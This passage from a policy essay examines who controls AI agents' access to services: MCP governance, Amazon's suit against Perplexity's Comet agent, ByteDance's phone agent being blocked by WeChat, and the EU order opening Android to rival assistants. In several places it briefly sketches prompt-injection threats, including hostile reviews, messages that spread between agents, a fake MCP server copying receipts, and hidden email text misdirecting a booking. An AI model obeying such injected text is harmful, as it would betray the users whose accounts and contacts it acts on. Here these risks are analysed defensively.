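The Lead Maintainers also control who succeeds them. Four days before the donation, Soria Parra (2025) proposed in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* that when one Lead Maintainer leaves, whoever remains should choose the replacement. Soria Parra rejected an open election because it could be slow and disruptive. The rule is now in force. The other Lead Maintainer at the time, Justin Spahr-Summers, has since stepped down, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainer update (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April 2026. Delimarsky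 was a strong candidate who had co-written the authorisation rules and led the November 2025 release. But the arrangement lets one Anthropic employee pick another for the most powerful job in the project without anyone else's agreement.

Changing the governance rules would be difficult without Anthropic's staff. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it, which means six of eight votes when the Lead Maintainers are counted. Two other Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton, also work at Anthropic, so the company's four employees could block any amendment if they voted together. They could not pass one alone, but the rules would let the Lead Maintainers first replace colleagues who disagreed.

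The donation added an outside check on amendments, which now also need the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP. It also moved the project's legal home out of Anthropic and gave the foundation's board a budget that can support the project. The maintainers kept their jobs and powers. As the project wrote in its announcement, "For MCP little changes." Anthropic also promised to keep maintaining core infrastructure, which is useful to everyone and keeps the project somewhat dependent on Anthropic.

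The licence is probably the best protection against misuse of these powers. New code and specification text normally come under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. If Anthropic's staff changed the protocol to favour Claude, the other companies could copy it and develop their own version. A threat to do this is much more credible from Microsoft or OpenAI than from the small mail company, whose version would be of little use unless ChatGPT and Claude supported it.

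### Who runs the lists

The specification defines how an agent connects to a server, but the agent still has to find one. MCP has an official registry for this, which Anthropic describes as "community-driven". The registry belongs to the project, so the Lead Maintainers make the final decisions about it, as they do for the specification.

Companies also keep their own directories. In December 2025, Claude's directory had just over 75 connectors, less than 1% of the number of public servers that Anthropic counted in the same announcement. A short list can be sensible because many public servers are tests or lack any authentication. It also means that a ticket seller can follow the specification perfectly and still not be shown to Claude's users. OpenAI has likewise been expanding the ways ChatGPT's users find connected tools, and the SNCF Connect and Eurostar apps depend on its choices about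 this.

Whoever runs such a directory has to decide which tools to admit, which to show first, when to remove one and whether to hear complaints about these decisions. MCP's governance rules cover the project's own work and leave these decisions to the company running the directory. The appeal to the Core Maintainers is for people whose proposals the project has closed. A ticket seller that ChatGPT leaves out, or lists and then passes over as it did in Skift's test, has to complain to OpenAI.

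Removing a dangerous tool is also harder when there are several lists. Suppose someone publishes a server that poses as the accountant's document service and copies every receipt it receives. The project could delete it from the official registry, but OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to remove it from their own directories, and an agent that had already connected might keep using it. The service whose data is at risk may be able to act fastest. When thieves stole Klue's tokens, Salesforce disabled the connection to its customers' accounts.

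The registry could become more powerful than a list of addresses. Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that MCP connects clients and servers that may have had no prior contact, without the kind of advance registration that Google requires, and that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. Nalley says the maintainers were considering remedies that included "registry-based trust" and automated tests of whether software follows the specification.

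If host applications refused any server that a trusted registry had not approved, the registry's operator would decide which servers could reach much of the market. This would fill one of the gaps in the open-standard model and would probably stop some thefts. It would also require admission criteria, someone to pay for the checks, and a way to challenge a refusal.

The Agentic AI Foundation has mostly not operated brokers itself. Its projects now include Agent Router, free software that sits between applications and MCP tools and lets an organisation manage access and monitor use. The foundation publishes the code, but whoever installs the software runs the broker.

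### Testing the claim of neutrality

The foundation's largest members sell the products that its standards connect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer agents. Microsoft also sells a service that puts many MCP tools behind one address and centralises their identity, permissions and monitoring, while AWS and Cloudflare host MCP servers for their customers. Several of these companies also supply maintainers. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a Core Maintainer and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*, sits on the board.

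The July 2026 revision shows how hard it is to tell influence from ordinary engineering. It removed sessions, so any machine in a data centre can now answer any request. It also put the name of each operation in a header, so a gateway can route or refuse a request without opening the message. Both changes suit companies that handle large volumes of MCP traffic, and AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare all welcomed them. But the maintainers say developers had been asking for sessions to be removed, and smaller companies benefited as well. Supabase, which hosts databases, had struggled to let its server pause and question the user. Under the new design, it can ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. The maintainers also promised at least twelve months' notice before removing an old feature, which matters most to firms with few engineers.

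There is better evidence that rivals restrain one another. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a shared way for tools to show forms and charts inside a conversation. Developers can now build one interface that works in both ChatGPT and Claude. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance, perhaps too generously, since the release came only seven weeks after the donation and the two companies had probably started earlier. Still, Anthropic accepted a design based partly on OpenAI's toolkit, along with an independent community project. More recently, the Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* announced that Luca Chang, who works at AWS, would join the two Lead Maintainers in managing the next release.

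Because the project keeps its proposals and decisions public, capture would leave evidence. For example, the maintainers might repeatedly close proposals that would help Anthropic's competitors, or the Lead Maintainers might veto changes that the other Core Maintainers supported. A new requirement might be cheap to meet for a company that already sells a broker but ruinous for one that runs a single server. The board might refuse to house a competing protocol, or a trusted registry might approve members' tools faster than nonmembers'.

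No clear case of this kind has emerged so far, and one recent decision points the other way. Surtani (2026) explains that the foundation used to admit only projects with wide use in production and a diverse set of maintainers, which kept out the newest work. The board and the Technical Committee have now created a "Sandbox" stage for early projects. Incumbents trying to protect their position would have had good reason to keep the old requirements. However, the foundation is only a year old, and most accounts of how it works come from the foundation or its members. In one of these, *A Stronger Voice*, Pineda (2026) concedes that the route to contributing had "stayed foggy" for many members.

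Competition among the members also does little for people whose interests none of them shares. For example, a consumer group might want MCP to require that users can read the records of what their agents did. It could submit a proposal like anyone else, but it would then have to convince the Core Maintainers, most of whom work for companies that would have to keep and hand over those records.

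## Amazon against Perplexity, and WeChat against Doubao

A company that doesn't want outside agents can decline to offer an MCP server, but as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, an agent in a user's browser can still use the company's site without its permission. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which can shop for its user, and the case led to the first federal appeals ruling on how American anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

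### From a warning to an injunction

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of what followed. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past the barrier, and Amazon alleges that the update was designed to do so. Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, in September.

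Amazon and Perplexity disagreed most about disclosure. A browser identifies itself to each site with a line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when its agent was active, because Amazon could have used it to block the agent. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent on 31 October, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and ordered it out of the store.

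Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's claim that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. Chesney found that Comet's agent entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon was likely to win on that basis, though the question was close. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the order never took effect because the Court of Appeals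 for the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin.

### Whose computer contacts Amazon

Comet runs on the traveller's own machine and works like any other browser until she uses its agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant. Suppose she asks it to find a suitcase on Amazon. Her browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular suitcase. Her browser clicks on it and requests the next page, and the process repeats.

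Perplexity's servers therefore receive the contents of Amazon's pages and direct the shopping, but only the traveller's computer exchanges messages with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the appeals court found the clearest description of this arrangement in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF, a digital-rights group, filed the brief with Mozilla and three other organisations in support of Perplexity.

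On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction against Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, No. 26-1444, in an opinion by Judge Milan D. Smith, Jr. To win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

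According to the law firm WSGR, the panel first found that Perplexity's own servers did not communicate with Amazon's. It then considered whether Perplexity gained access indirectly through the Assistant. The panel concluded that the user gains access, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and returning instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

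The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The panel worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of customers who asked an agent to shop for them. It rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one. California's statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on who gains or causes the access.

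Amazon reasonably replied that Perplexity's servers play an active role when they choose the next click inside a customer's account. The panel's test identifies which machine sends the request, but it is a much weaker guide to who is in control.

### How Power Ventures and Van Buren bear on the result

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's social media accounts, and Facebook users had willingly given it their passwords. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power Ventures needed permission from both the users and Facebook, so a host platform could overrule its own users.

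The August panel did not treat that precedent as decisive, although Perplexity also had its users' permission and a letter telling it to stop. The panel pointed out that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether the access was authorised. The panel never reached the question of authorisation for Perplexity. *Power Ventures* remains good law, so a host platform can still rely on it against a company that does access its computers.

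*Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, helped Perplexity in two ways. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search, though his department forbade searches for private purposes. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because authorisation under the law depends on whether a person may enter a system or a part of it, whatever his reasons. The panel took its definition of access as entry from this ruling. The Court also warned against readings of the law that would make commonplace computer use a crime, a concern that also appears in the August opinion.

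In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu thinks the law should build further on *Van Buren*. Wu argues that a customer with a valid password has already passed Amazon's gate, so Amazon is objecting to how she shops when it objects to her software. Wu would presume that an agent has its user's authorisation as long as it is doing the task she gave it, wherever its servers are. The presumption would no longer hold if the provider used her session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

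This test better captures what matters to the user, but it is harder to apply because Amazon cannot see what she asked for. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest in a lawsuit. That may be enough against a provider that systematically misuses accounts, but it helps less when prompt injection has misled an agent, which then serves neither its user nor its provider. *Van Buren* also left open whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do, so the Supreme Court has not endorsed Wu's argument.

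### After the August ruling

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

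The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel limited its ruling to the facts before it and declined to say whether different facts might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that gave it entry to Amazon's servers.

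Contract claims were available to Amazon from the start. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the panel's opinion as narrow, and a footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying public data was not unauthorised access, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

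Amazon's terms most clearly bind its shoppers, who accepted them. In a comment below McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves those shoppers. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one Amazon can pursue. Shops are reluctant to ban people who are trying to buy things. Wu notes that Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who send agents, but that nothing in the record suggests it has closed any over the Assistant.

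Amazon can also keep blocking agents by technical means. On 20 September it began to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse's users saw a notice that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The ruling does not require a host to admit any agent, so a user whose agent is blocked gains nothing from it. It is less clear whether a provider may disguise its agent to get past a block. WSGR lists trespass, interference with contracts and the federal ban on circumventing technical protections among the claims the panel did not address.

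The ruling's reach is most doubtful for agents that run on the provider's own servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer, so OpenAI's machines would request the suitcase page from Amazon, and *Power Ventures* would be much harder to avoid. Two agents could buy the same suitcase with the same customer's permission, and only the one whose browser runs on the provider's servers would risk liability under the CFAA. This gives providers a reason to keep the browser on the customer's device, but doing so does little for her privacy, since Comet still sends pictures of her account pages to Perplexity.

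### Amazon's reasons for refusing agents

Amazon argues in its complaint that tools like Comet endanger customers because they act inside password-protected accounts. The danger is real because strangers write most of the product listings and reviews on Amazon, and an agent reads them while logged in to an account that may have a saved card and home address. A hostile review could do to a shopping agent what the stranger's message did to the traveller's mail agent. If something went wrong, the customer would probably complain to Amazon first.

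Amazon's objections to Muse are similar. It says that Muse does not identify itself, collects account data and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage that the agent can use but not read. An outside assessor could check which company is right, but for now Amazon both makes the accusation and decides whether to block the agent.

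Providers can mishandle the data their agents see. On 30 November 2026, Perplexity faced a class action over whether a Comet setting that controls access to browsing history works as it should (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). The claim is unproven, and it concerns what Perplexity owes Comet's users. It would better support a rule on how agents handle data than a retailer's right to exclude all agents.

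Amazon's second argument is that Comet degrades the shopping experience and prevents customers from benefiting from pages tailored to them, and that agents like Muse show people products without regard to their shopping history. Some customers may get worse recommendations. But a customer who prefers the Assistant's choice has decided that for herself, and Amazon also shows advertisements on the tailored pages.

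Perplexity says this is Amazon's real motive. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Perplexity's complaint about "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with. Perplexity has its own interest, since it wants shoppers to start with Comet.

Amazon also sends out agents. Its "Buy for Me" feature buys products on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers, and some brands have complained that it listed their products without permission. This is hard to reconcile with an Amazon spokesperson's statement about Muse that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Wu concludes more broadly that a platform veto becomes unworkable once every large platform both receives and sends agents. Other retailers have begun to negotiate instead. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, lets outside agents find products and check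 out through its own system.

### Restrictions that would serve security alone

One way to tell whether a restriction serves security or commercial interests is to ask if it would still make sense if Amazon sold no advertising and had no agent. The host should also be willing to apply the restriction to its own agent and to lift it once the risk has gone.

| Restriction | Security risk it reduces | Commercial benefit to Amazon |
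|---|---|---|
| No storage of customers' passwords by the agent provider | Theft of many passwords at once | Little |
| Customer's confirmation before a payment or a new delivery address | Purchases by a misled or faulty agent | Little, if Amazon's own agent must ask too |
| A cap on requests from each account | Overload and bulk copying | Little, if the cap leaves room for ordinary shopping |
| Suspension of an agent after a documented break-in | Further misuse of accounts | Little, if access returns after the repair |
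| A requirement that agents identify themselves | Abuse that nobody can trace | Potentially large, since Amazon can block any agent it recognises |
| A ban on all outside agents | All of the above | Large |
| A requirement to show Amazon's recommendations | None | Large |

The first four would serve only security. Identification is more awkward, because Amazon needs it to tell a faulty agent from a customer, but Perplexity has reason to fear it, since Amazon had said in advance that it would not allow the agent. A duty to identify would be much easier to accept if platforms could refuse agents only on limited grounds. Congress could set that limit by giving users a right to delegate.

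### A phone that operated other companies' apps

Comet's agent works inside one browser. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview in China of an agent that could operate apps across a whole phone. The agent, named after ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, ran on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that cost 3,499 yuan (about $500).

A user could ask the agent to compare the price of a meal across several delivery apps, and it would read the screen, work out where to press, and generate the taps itself. Android prevents one app from pressing buttons in another unless it has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which is reserved for software that the phone's maker has approved. ByteDance obtained this permission through ZTE. ZTE, the device platform, had thus opened every app on the phone to the agent, and the companies that made those apps had no say.

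Within two days, users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging them out or refusing their logins because of an abnormal environment. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the phone might have triggered existing security checks. On 3 December ByteDance switched off the agent's ability to operate WeChat. Users met similar obstacles in Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and some banking apps, which also treated the automated control as a security risk.

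ByteDance announced wider limits on 5 December, restricting the agent's use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and in collecting the rewards that apps offer for activity. The banking and payment limits protect users, whose savings a misled agent could lose. The limit on collecting rewards mainly protects app owners, who were paying for human attention. In competitive games, the limits protect other players, who could fairly object to playing against an agent.

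ByteDance defended the design by saying that users had to authorise the agent, that the agent handed control back to them for payments and identity checks, and that the company neither stored screen contents on its servers nor used them for training. According to Chinese press reports, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, told staff in January 2026 that sending recordings of people's screens to the cloud was unsafe and irresponsible. Tencent was also a competitor. It had already put its own assistant, Yuanbao, inside WeChat, and its president had said that WeChat would eventually have an agent.

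ByteDance retreated in that first week without a regulator's order, and existing Chinese law gave each side some support. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business from bypassing another's technical protections to obtain data the other lawfully holds, which favours Tencent. But in 2021 the industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services, and WeChat began to let users open outside links in private chats. Regulators had therefore already limited WeChat's power to exclude competitors, though a link exposes far less than an agent that can read the screen.

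### Other people's messages

Tencent has a conflict of interest similar to Amazon's, but it has a stronger reason to refuse agents access to WeChat. The traveller's Amazon account contains mostly her own information, such as her orders, card and address, and she can decide to share it with Perplexity and accept the risk. Her WeChat chats also contain what her friends wrote to her, perhaps about an illness or a divorce, and her consent does not cover their messages. If an agent sends a screenshot of a chat to a server, the friend may never find out and has no setting to prevent it.

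The Beijing Intellectual Property Court dealt with a similar problem in 2016. Maimai, a professional networking app, had collected information from the social network Weibo about people who had never joined Maimai but appeared in its users' phone contacts. The court ruled against Maimai, holding that an outside company taking such data through a platform needs the platform's permission and the user's consent to the new use, in addition to the consent the user first gave the platform. Under this approach the platform partly represents people who are absent from the transaction, but it does so imperfectly, because it can also withhold permission in order to shut out a competitor.

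Messages can also harm the people who receive them. The shopper usually bears the cost of a mistaken purchase and can return it, but a message sent in her name reaches someone who trusts her and cannot be taken back once read. A hostile message might even spread, if each agent that read it were tricked into forwarding it to the user's contacts. *Power Ventures*, the American precedent most favourable to host platforms, involved messages that an outside company caused to be sent through Facebook.

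But protecting third parties' data does not justify every refusal. People already forward messages and take screenshots, and outside mail programs have long handled email from people who never agreed to it. An agent differs mainly in scale, since it can read years of conversations in minutes and send them to a company that the user's friends didn't choose. People also use WeChat to pay, order food and book taxis, and a friend's privacy is no reason to stop an agent from booking a taxi.

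A narrower policy could keep agents out of stored conversations but let them use these other services. It could also let an agent read only the messages the user selects, preferably on her own device, and send a message she has just read and approved. An agent that works from screenshots can't easily respect such limits, because it sees whatever the screen shows. WeChat would have to offer a separate interface for agents, and Tencent would then decide how much to leave out of it.

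## The European order to open Android to rival assistants

ByteDance's agent could press buttons in other companies' apps because a phone maker, ZTE, chose to let it. In Europe, Google mostly makes that choice, because its Android system runs the phones of about 60% of the EU's mobile users. Google has reserved the Android capabilities most useful to an assistant, such as acting inside other apps, almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to open those capabilities to competitors.

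### Article 6(7) and its exception

The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places ongoing duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms through which other businesses reach their customers. The Commission designated Google a gatekeeper for Android and several other services in September 2023. The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel (2026) favours this approach because the duties apply in advance, whereas an ordinary antitrust case can take a decade to produce a remedy.

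Under Article 6(7), which covers operating systems, if Google's own services can use a phone feature that Android controls, Google must let competing services use it just as effectively and free of charge. Google may improve Gemini itself as much as it likes, but it may not give Gemini better access to the phone than ChatGPT or Claude can get. That would be self-preferencing by a device platform, which is hard for users to notice because a rival with worse access just looks like a worse assistant.

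Under the article's one exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop outside access from compromising the integrity of the operating system or its features, if it can justify them. Most of the dispute over Android concerns what counts as integrity and who decides whether a particular assistant threatens it.

Because Article 6(7) is so general, the Commission can issue a specification decision, which sets out what one gatekeeper must do to comply. The procedure takes six months; the Commission opened the Android case on 27 January 2026, published draft measures for comment on 27 April, and adopted the final text in July. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision binds Google but carries no fine, because the Commission did not assess whether Google had broken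 the law. If Google failed to comply, the Commission could bring a separate case. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide annual revenue.

### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, sorts the features into four groups. Google may require certification for five of the features.

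| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Appear over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' stored data | Search what apps keep on the phone, in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
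| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Call tasks that other apps have published | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps as a person would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Android's on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone | No |
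| Resources | Own on-device models | Install and run its maker's models | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

A useful assistant needs something from every group. *All for one and one for none*, Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the April draft, argues that covering all the groups makes it harder for Google to comply at one layer while blocking competitors at another.

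Google must provide the features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It may not add unnecessary settings or consent steps, or require users to make a rival assistant their default before it can use the features. When Gemini gains a new function within one of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time. Phone makers can still sell the default position and preinstall assistants of their choice, so a competitor without such a deal has to persuade each user to download its assistant.

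### A taxi to the hotel

Suppose the traveller has installed ChatGPT on her Android phone. In Lyon, with the phone in her pocket, she says ChatGPT's wake word and asks for a taxi to her hotel.

The phone first has to recognise the wake word. Google must let OpenAI supply a sound model for that word, which the phone stores and uses to detect it, as it does for "Hey Google".

ChatGPT then needs the address, which is in a confirmation email. Google must let ChatGPT search the data that apps keep on the phone, through the same central system as Google's own services. This works only if the mail app has chosen to share that data and the traveller has agreed.

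ChatGPT can book the taxi in two ways. One is to call a task such as "book a ride" directly and supply a destination, if the taxi company has published one. Android's system for this is AppFunctions, which utzcoz (2026), a developer's blog, likens to an MCP that runs on the phone. The taxi company decides whether to publish the task, and the traveller decides whether ChatGPT may use it. But the company may not be able to limit the task to Gemini. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary highly critical of the order, interprets it as preventing Google from offering app makers that choice.

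If the taxi company has published nothing, ChatGPT can use screen automation instead. Android opens the taxi app in a separate virtual window, where the assistant reads the screen and imitates the traveller's taps while she uses the phone for something else. Google currently reserves this system, called Computer Control, for its own services. The traveller must consent, but the Commission describes no similar choice for the taxi company. A dispute like the one between WeChat and Doubao could therefore arise in Europe, but with a regulator supporting the agent's access. The order binds only Google, so the taxi company's servers could still refuse the booking.

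Google may withhold the email search and both booking routes if ChatGPT is not certified. Even then, it must provide the wake word, the live view of the screen and the ability to run in the background. An uncertified ChatGPT could therefore hear the request, and read the address if it were on the screen, but Google could stop it from ordering the car. Google must not charge OpenAI for access or attach any commercial condition to certification.

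None of this will be available before 2027. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. The features are due in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

### What changed between April and July

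The April draft contained nothing like this certification scheme. In its response to the consultation, Apple (2026) objected that the draft left user consent as the only protection for the system's integrity and prevented effective vetting of the apps that asked for access. Apple found nothing in the draft that would let Google exclude even a company that Google knew was acting unlawfully. Apple was also concerned about its own operating system, and warned the Commission against applying the same measures to iOS. Its objection was still sound, because users cannot learn from a consent screen whether an assistant resists prompt injection.

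*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, had already proposed a compromise. It would leave ordinary app-level access open to everyone and reserve deep access for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The July decision has a similar structure, but Google writes the conditions for certification.

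Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the draft and final texts paragraph by paragraph and finds several other changes in Google's favour. The draft often required Google to provide a particular programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that outside software can call. For waking an assistant and acting in apps, the final text mostly requires an equivalent result and lets Google choose the method.

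| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of assistants | User consent, on Apple's reading | Certification for five features |
| Main deadline | Early 2027 | August 2027, or August 2028 for simultaneous wake words |
| Technical form | Often a specified API | Often an equivalent result by any method |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public versions of final reports on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |

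### How much control Google got back

The Wolters Kluwer analysis concludes that the decision lets Google keep one of its controls on access. The five restricted features are nearly the same as the five that matter most to a rival, because they let an assistant understand what is happening and act on it. A competitor cannot match Gemini at either until it has its certificate.

Google drafts the conditions that a competitor must meet, and they can be vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". What counts as "adequately hardened" is a matter of judgment, and a strict reading could exclude almost any competitor, because even the most resistant models that Wang and colleagues tested were vulnerable to prompt injection. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant on a "consistent body of evidence"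 of serious and immediate harm to users, but the decision does not set out how strong the evidence must be.

Independent bodies can also certify assistants, which ought to limit Google's discretion, although Google approves those bodies, can revoke the certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) complain that outside certifiers could admit an app "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". That can be true even if Google chooses the certifiers, provided it does not review each approval. Google also wants the final decision on approvals.

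They also report that users must be able to bypass certification and grant any app even screen automation, a requirement that does not appear in the Commission's questions and answers. This could weaken Google's control considerably or hardly at all, depending on how easy the bypass is to use. If it takes two taps, an assistant that was refused certification can tell the traveller how to do it, but almost nobody will use a bypass that Google puts behind five alarming warnings. The Commission has forbidden unnecessary friction, but some friction is necessary because a fraudster on the telephone could talk a victim through two taps.

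Google has more control than the April draft would have given it, but much less than it had before the order. It can no longer reserve the features for Gemini, it must consult competitors and the Commission on the terms, and it has four weeks to make a decision it could once have put off indefinitely. Of the four jobs in running the mediation layer, the Commission has taken over much of the rule-writing. Google still runs the broker, has a large say in who may use it, and picks who will hear complaints.

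### The security objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman object most forcefully to the treatment of ambient data. The order bars Google from requiring certification before an app receives a live feed from the microphone, camera and screen, which is the access that makers of spyware want most. Oddly, an assistant may still need certification to dim the screen. The Commission answers that competitors get these feeds under the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google's services, and that EU privacy and security law still applies. Equal conditions are a good way to stop Google from favoring its own services, but they protect less well against spyware, because Google knows who wrote Gemini, while any developer could ask for the feeds.

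The objection about prompt injection is also serious, but it applies to Gemini too. If hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT send the taxi to the wrong town, similar text might mislead Gemini, which already has this access. This risk justifies testing every assistant, including Google's, but it doesn't show that Google should run the tests.

The post also cites two less relevant figures, the $442 billion lost to scams in a year and the share of people who receive scam calls every week. These show that criminals target phones, but not that certified assistants would add to the losses. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, published on the day of the decision, adds that phone makers already help vet the assistants that get deep access. Google therefore accepts that outside assistants can be safe, as long as the companies that control the phones choose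 them.

The Commission has sometimes sounded more confident than its evidence allows. *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says* (Hirst, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told the press that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of data they share. Nobody can know yet whether that data will stay private, because Google has not written the certification terms or built the access.

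An independent technical assessment would help, but so far there is only expert opinion. Twelve security specialists signed Google's post in support of its call to consult cybersecurity professionals. Several of them work for testing and certification companies, which know the subject well but might also be paid to carry out the assessments. One signatory, David Rogers, had called the April draft of the measures dangerous to "every citizen of this world", but the Commission added certification after that draft. *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treats the security argument as a lobbying strategy. It may well be one, but a company can lobby with a true argument, so the objections still need an answer on the merits.

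Apple proposes a different design, in which an outside assistant would send its request to a trusted agent built into the operating system instead of accessing the email or taxi app itself. The agent would check the request against what the user wanted and then carry it out. This would have advantages, since ChatGPT would learn only what it needed for the booking, and the system could stop a request that a hostile message had planted. It would also make the device platform a complete broker. Apple's agent would see every task that people gave to Apple's competitors, and a slow or overcautious agent would make all of them look bad. Daring Fireball doubts that the Commission would accept the idea and adds that Apple has not published technical details.

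### The earlier order on the iPhone

The Commission had used this method on Apple in March 2025. That decision covered nine iOS features used by connected devices such as headphones and watches. It required Apple to let other companies' products do things that Apple's own could do, such as pair with an iPhone as easily as AirPods do, or display its notifications.

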